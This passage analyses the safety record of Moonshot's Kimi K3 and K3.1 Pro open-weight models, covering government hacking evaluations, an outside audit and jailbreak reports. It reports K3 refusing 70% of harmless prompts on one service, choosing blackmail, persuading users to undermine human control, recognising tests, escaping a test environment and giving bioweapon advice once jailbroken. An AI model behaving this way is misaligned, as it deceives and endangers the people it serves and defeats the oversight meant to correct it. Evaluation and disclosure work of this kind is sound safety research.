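Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect and repair their own software. It particularly emphasises old systems, which seldom get a security review. A hospital or small manufacturer, for example, may depend on code that no specialist has read for years. With an open model, it could examine that code on its own or rented machines, without sending the code to an AI company or having a closed model's filters block legitimate work.

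Independent results support the first half of this argument, that K3.1 Pro is good at defensive work. The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures how well models find flaws in source code, confirm them and fix them without breaking the program. None of its tasks involve writing a working exploit. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. On one component, covering 131 open-source C and C++ projects, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95%.

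DeepSeek's model was ahead of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test and behind it on this defensive index. That is consistent with the removal having weakened attack more than defence, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove it, and DeepSeek's lead on the exploit test may be a single task. To settle the question, Moonshot would need to run both versions of K3.1 Pro on defensive tasks. Removing security data could easily have made the model worse for defenders too, in which case Moonshot's precaution conflicts with its argument for openness.

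The other half of the argument, that defenders gain more than attackers, is harder to support. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows this with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

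Firefox has a large team and updates quickly, but the maker of an old program may have closed or stopped issuing updates, and finding a flaw protects no one unless somebody can still repair it. Old software, Moonshot's favourite example, therefore has the most to gain from a cheap security review but is also the easiest target for an attacker with the same model. Moonshot's own test, which measures much the same skill that Lee demonstrated, used recently disclosed flaws, and the released model succeeded on 81% of them.

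Fasano and colleagues also accept that open models with strong hacking skills can help people secure their systems. The disagreement is mostly about whether defenders should get the ability before everyone else or at the same time.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot AI released the weights on Hugging Face at the start of November under its own licence, according to its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Outsiders could then, in principle, repeat the exploit measurements. Searches in early December 2026 found no independent test of the released weights' ability to write exploits. The Artificial Analysis results date from the October launch, when only Moonshot was running the model. ExploitBench would be an obvious check. UK AISI and CAISI used it on K3, and it measures nearly the same skill as Moonshot's test, which is developing a complete exploit for a given flaw.

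Testing the published weights would still not show what happens when somebody trains them further. The accounts of the launch by Baptista, Constantin and Maier mention no experiment in which Moonshot tried to restore the lost ability. The removal offers little protection if a modest amount of extra training can undo it. Material for that training is not scarce. The C and C++ tasks in the Cyber Index, for example, come from a collection of 920 that researchers at Berkeley assembled. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because K3.1 Pro is as large as K3 and therefore expensive to train, but it would deter amateurs more than a well-funded criminal group or a state.

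It is also unclear what Moonshot counted as "cyber-related". An exploit tutorial obviously qualifies, but a discussion of why a program crashes when it reads past the end of a list, or a record of a bug fix, could count as security material or as ordinary debugging. A narrow filter leaves much of the relevant knowledge in place, while a broad one damages the coding ability that Moonshot sells. Judging by the scores, either the company chose a fairly narrow filter, or general coding skill accounts for most of the hacking ability and no filter of this kind could have removed it. The second possibility is more troubling for other developers hoping to copy the method. Moonshot could help distinguish the two by publishing its filtering rules and the amount of data they removed.

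The three accounts of the launch describe no equivalent step for biological or chemical data. Moonshot may have taken one without announcing it, but its stated principle covers only hacking. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site IT Home, reproduces a model comparison in which K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 81.9. All six models in the comparison scored within three points of one another, so the benchmark hardly separates them, and a general biology score does not measure uplift.

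## How Moonshot has answered outside testers

Moonshot chose what to test and what to report in everything it published about K2, K3 and K3.1 Pro. An open-weight developer can hardly stop outside testers from making their own choices, because they can run the model themselves. Outside testing began before K3. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, which *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) cites. K3 drew more scrutiny and gave Moonshot more occasions to reply.

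### The British and American test of K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment, which covered only hacking, on 23 July 2026. This was a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into an attack. Early stages include making the program crash. Later, the model has to read and write memory that should be out of reach, and then control which instructions the program runs. The last stage is full code execution, which means running any code on the target.

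K3's score of 32% came entirely from partial progress. It did not reach the last stage, full code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. At the 95% confidence level, K3's zero out of 41 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine ended around step 15 on average. The two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

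K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. That calculation fits the simulation better than a real company, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

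K3 was therefore well behind the frontier but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. Publishing K3's weights would let anyone download a model more capable at hacking than those already available.

The testers' finding on safeguards was less favourable to Moonshot, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. The gap between the two was much smaller for K3.

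#### Access and effect on the release

UK AISI and CAISI don't mention any access that Moonshot arranged, and their assessment includes no comment from the company. They probably used the hosted model much as a paying customer would, since the weights weren't public yet. They ran only some of their usual tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Early access to the weights might have allowed a fuller test while the results could still have changed the release.

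The assessment evidently did not delay the release. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights came out on 27 July, as promised. Moonshot may still have taken the results into account, since it could reasonably have read the scores as support for going ahead. The safeguards finding is harder to reconcile with an unchanged schedule, although four days would have been very little time to retrain a model of K3's size. The Seoul commitments' clause on outside evaluations did not bind Moonshot, and the company has not said publicly what it did with the assessment.

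### Two reports in August

According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the American firm Frontier Security said in early August that K3 had escaped a test environment made by UK AISI but had not tried to breach other companies' websites. The newspaper reported that Moonshot did not immediately comment.

Agarwal's audit, dated 10 August, is smaller than the government assessment but covers more kinds of behaviour. Agarwal tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and through the American host Together, which ran the official weights with reasoning off and without that filter. The table gives the main results.

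| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a scenario that offers the chance | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The refusal figures are the most relevant to Moonshot's claims. The company apparently ran a filter on its own service that it had not described in K3's launch post or model card. The filter was so strict that most of the harmless prompts in one test got an empty answer. Without it, as on any downloaded copy, K3 refused far fewer harmless prompts but answered 13.5% of the unsafe ones, compared with 2% with the filter.

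The service let K3 attempt cyberattacks in the government test despite this filter. Perhaps the filter is stricter on biology than on hacking, since it also blocked 93% of the questions in a biology test. Moonshot may also have tightened it between the two tests.

Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning stage at the same time, so either could explain the differences in honesty, blackmail and persuasion. The refusal figures in the audit's appendix also don't match those in the main text. I would not rely much on any single percentage here, but the size of the gap between the set-ups matters for anyone who quotes one safety figure for K3.

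K3 also tends to recognise when it is being tested. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records by hand, and all of them identified the scenario as a test. Of these, 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers designed the scenarios. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how K3 behaves elsewhere, because it may act differently when it takes a situation to be real. K3 also sometimes behaved badly despite recognising the test. In the version without the filter, it identified the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the runs.

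Some of the results favour Moonshot. K3 scored 0.048 on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of 313 harmful prompts where a lower score is safer, compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3 also never leaked documents or let a person die in the two other scenarios where it could have. Agarwal concludes that the remaining risk comes less from how K3 behaves as released than from the knowledge it spreads and what others can train it to do.

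Agarwal offered Moonshot a right of reply on 6 August, four days before publication, promised to print any answer word for word, and lists the response as pending. That was short notice, and a company may not prioritize a one-person audit, but the offer gave Moonshot an easy way to explain the filter.

### Mindgard's warning

Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could jailbreak two Kimi models, or get them to ignore their safety limits. The models were K2.6 and K3 Swarm, apparently a version of K3 that runs many agents at once. Once jailbroken, they gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, and made further harmful suggestions without being asked. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, also listed terrorist attacks, sarin gas, malware and bringing down aircraft among the subjects they covered, according to Fox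 News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026).

The dates come mostly from *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article that relays the BBC's reporting:

- **27 July:** Mindgard emails Moonshot about the problem.
- **About 3 August:** Mindgard follows up.
- **12 September:** Mindgard publishes its findings in a blog post.
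- **September:** The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot contacts Mindgard for the first time.
- **29 September:** The BBC publishes its story and reports that Moonshot is conducting an internal review.

Mindgard's first email arrived on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, so even a prompt reply would probably have come too late to change what people downloaded. Moonshot could still have warned the companies hosting K3, adjusted the filter on its own service, or used the findings to train its next model, all of which were easier in July than in September.

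A quick response mattered more for another of Mindgard's findings. The firm believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers and connect from there to the internet, which would let them use the service to attack others. Chatbots often run code on the developer's servers as a normal feature, so how serious this is depends on how well Moonshot isolates that code. But Moonshot controls the service and could fix the problem for every user at once.

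#### What Moonshot said

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI" (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). It said that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and told Mindgard by email that the models had a "high refusal rate" when Moonshot itself tested such requests.

Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them, according to וולמן (2026), *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet. Garraghan replied that Moonshot had known about them since 27 July and that Mindgard had withheld the main details of how it bypassed the safeguards.

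Garraghan's argument is stronger. Mindgard published its blog post 47 days after its first email. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes after 45 days, while Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90. Mindgard's wait was at the short end of the normal range, but waiting periods exist to give the maker time to prepare a fix, and Moonshot hadn't replied to either message. Moonshot's objection would be stronger if the problem with its servers was still unfixed on 12 September and the blog post helped attackers find it.

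The emails may not have reached anyone at Moonshot responsible for handling them. Late July was unusually busy for the company. That would explain the silence without suggesting bad faith, but it would also mean that a warning about biological weapons could go unread for weeks. Companies usually address this problem by publishing a contact address for safety reports and promising to respond within a set time.

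Garraghan told Fox News that his firm had found similar problems in American models and called them "a fundamental flaw in the technology". A successful jailbreak doesn't show that the instructions would work. In Agarwal's audit, K3 correctly answered 88.9% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o. But choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, so this score doesn't show how dangerous the advice was.

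Searches found no news of the internal review's outcome after 2 October 2026. When וולמן wrote on 1 October, Mindgard had not yet confirmed that Moonshot's answers satisfied it.

### The "high refusal rate"

Moonshot's statement about refusals is its most specific reply to any outside tester, and it may well be true. A model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, depends heavily on which requests the tester sends and how hard the tester tries. Moonshot's own red-teaming of K2 had already shown this in 2025.

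*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this newer model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under adversarial testing.

Moonshot could therefore have reported a 99.7% refusal rate for K3.1 Pro, and it would have been accurate for people who simply ask. Such refusals stop casual or impulsive users but give little protection against someone prepared to look for a way round them, as Mindgard was imitating. Moonshot's reply did not contradict Mindgard's findings, because the two were about different situations.

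In making this claim, Moonshot also did not say whether it tested its models with or without the filter on its own service. In Agarwal's results, the refusal rate for unsafe prompts was 98% with the filter and 86.5% without it. Both figures might count as high, but a user of the unfiltered version would get an answer to about one unsafe prompt in seven, compared with one in fifty on Moonshot's service. For others to check the claim, Moonshot would need to publish the number and type of requests, the version it tested, and the results for both plain requests and attacks. It published most of this for K2.
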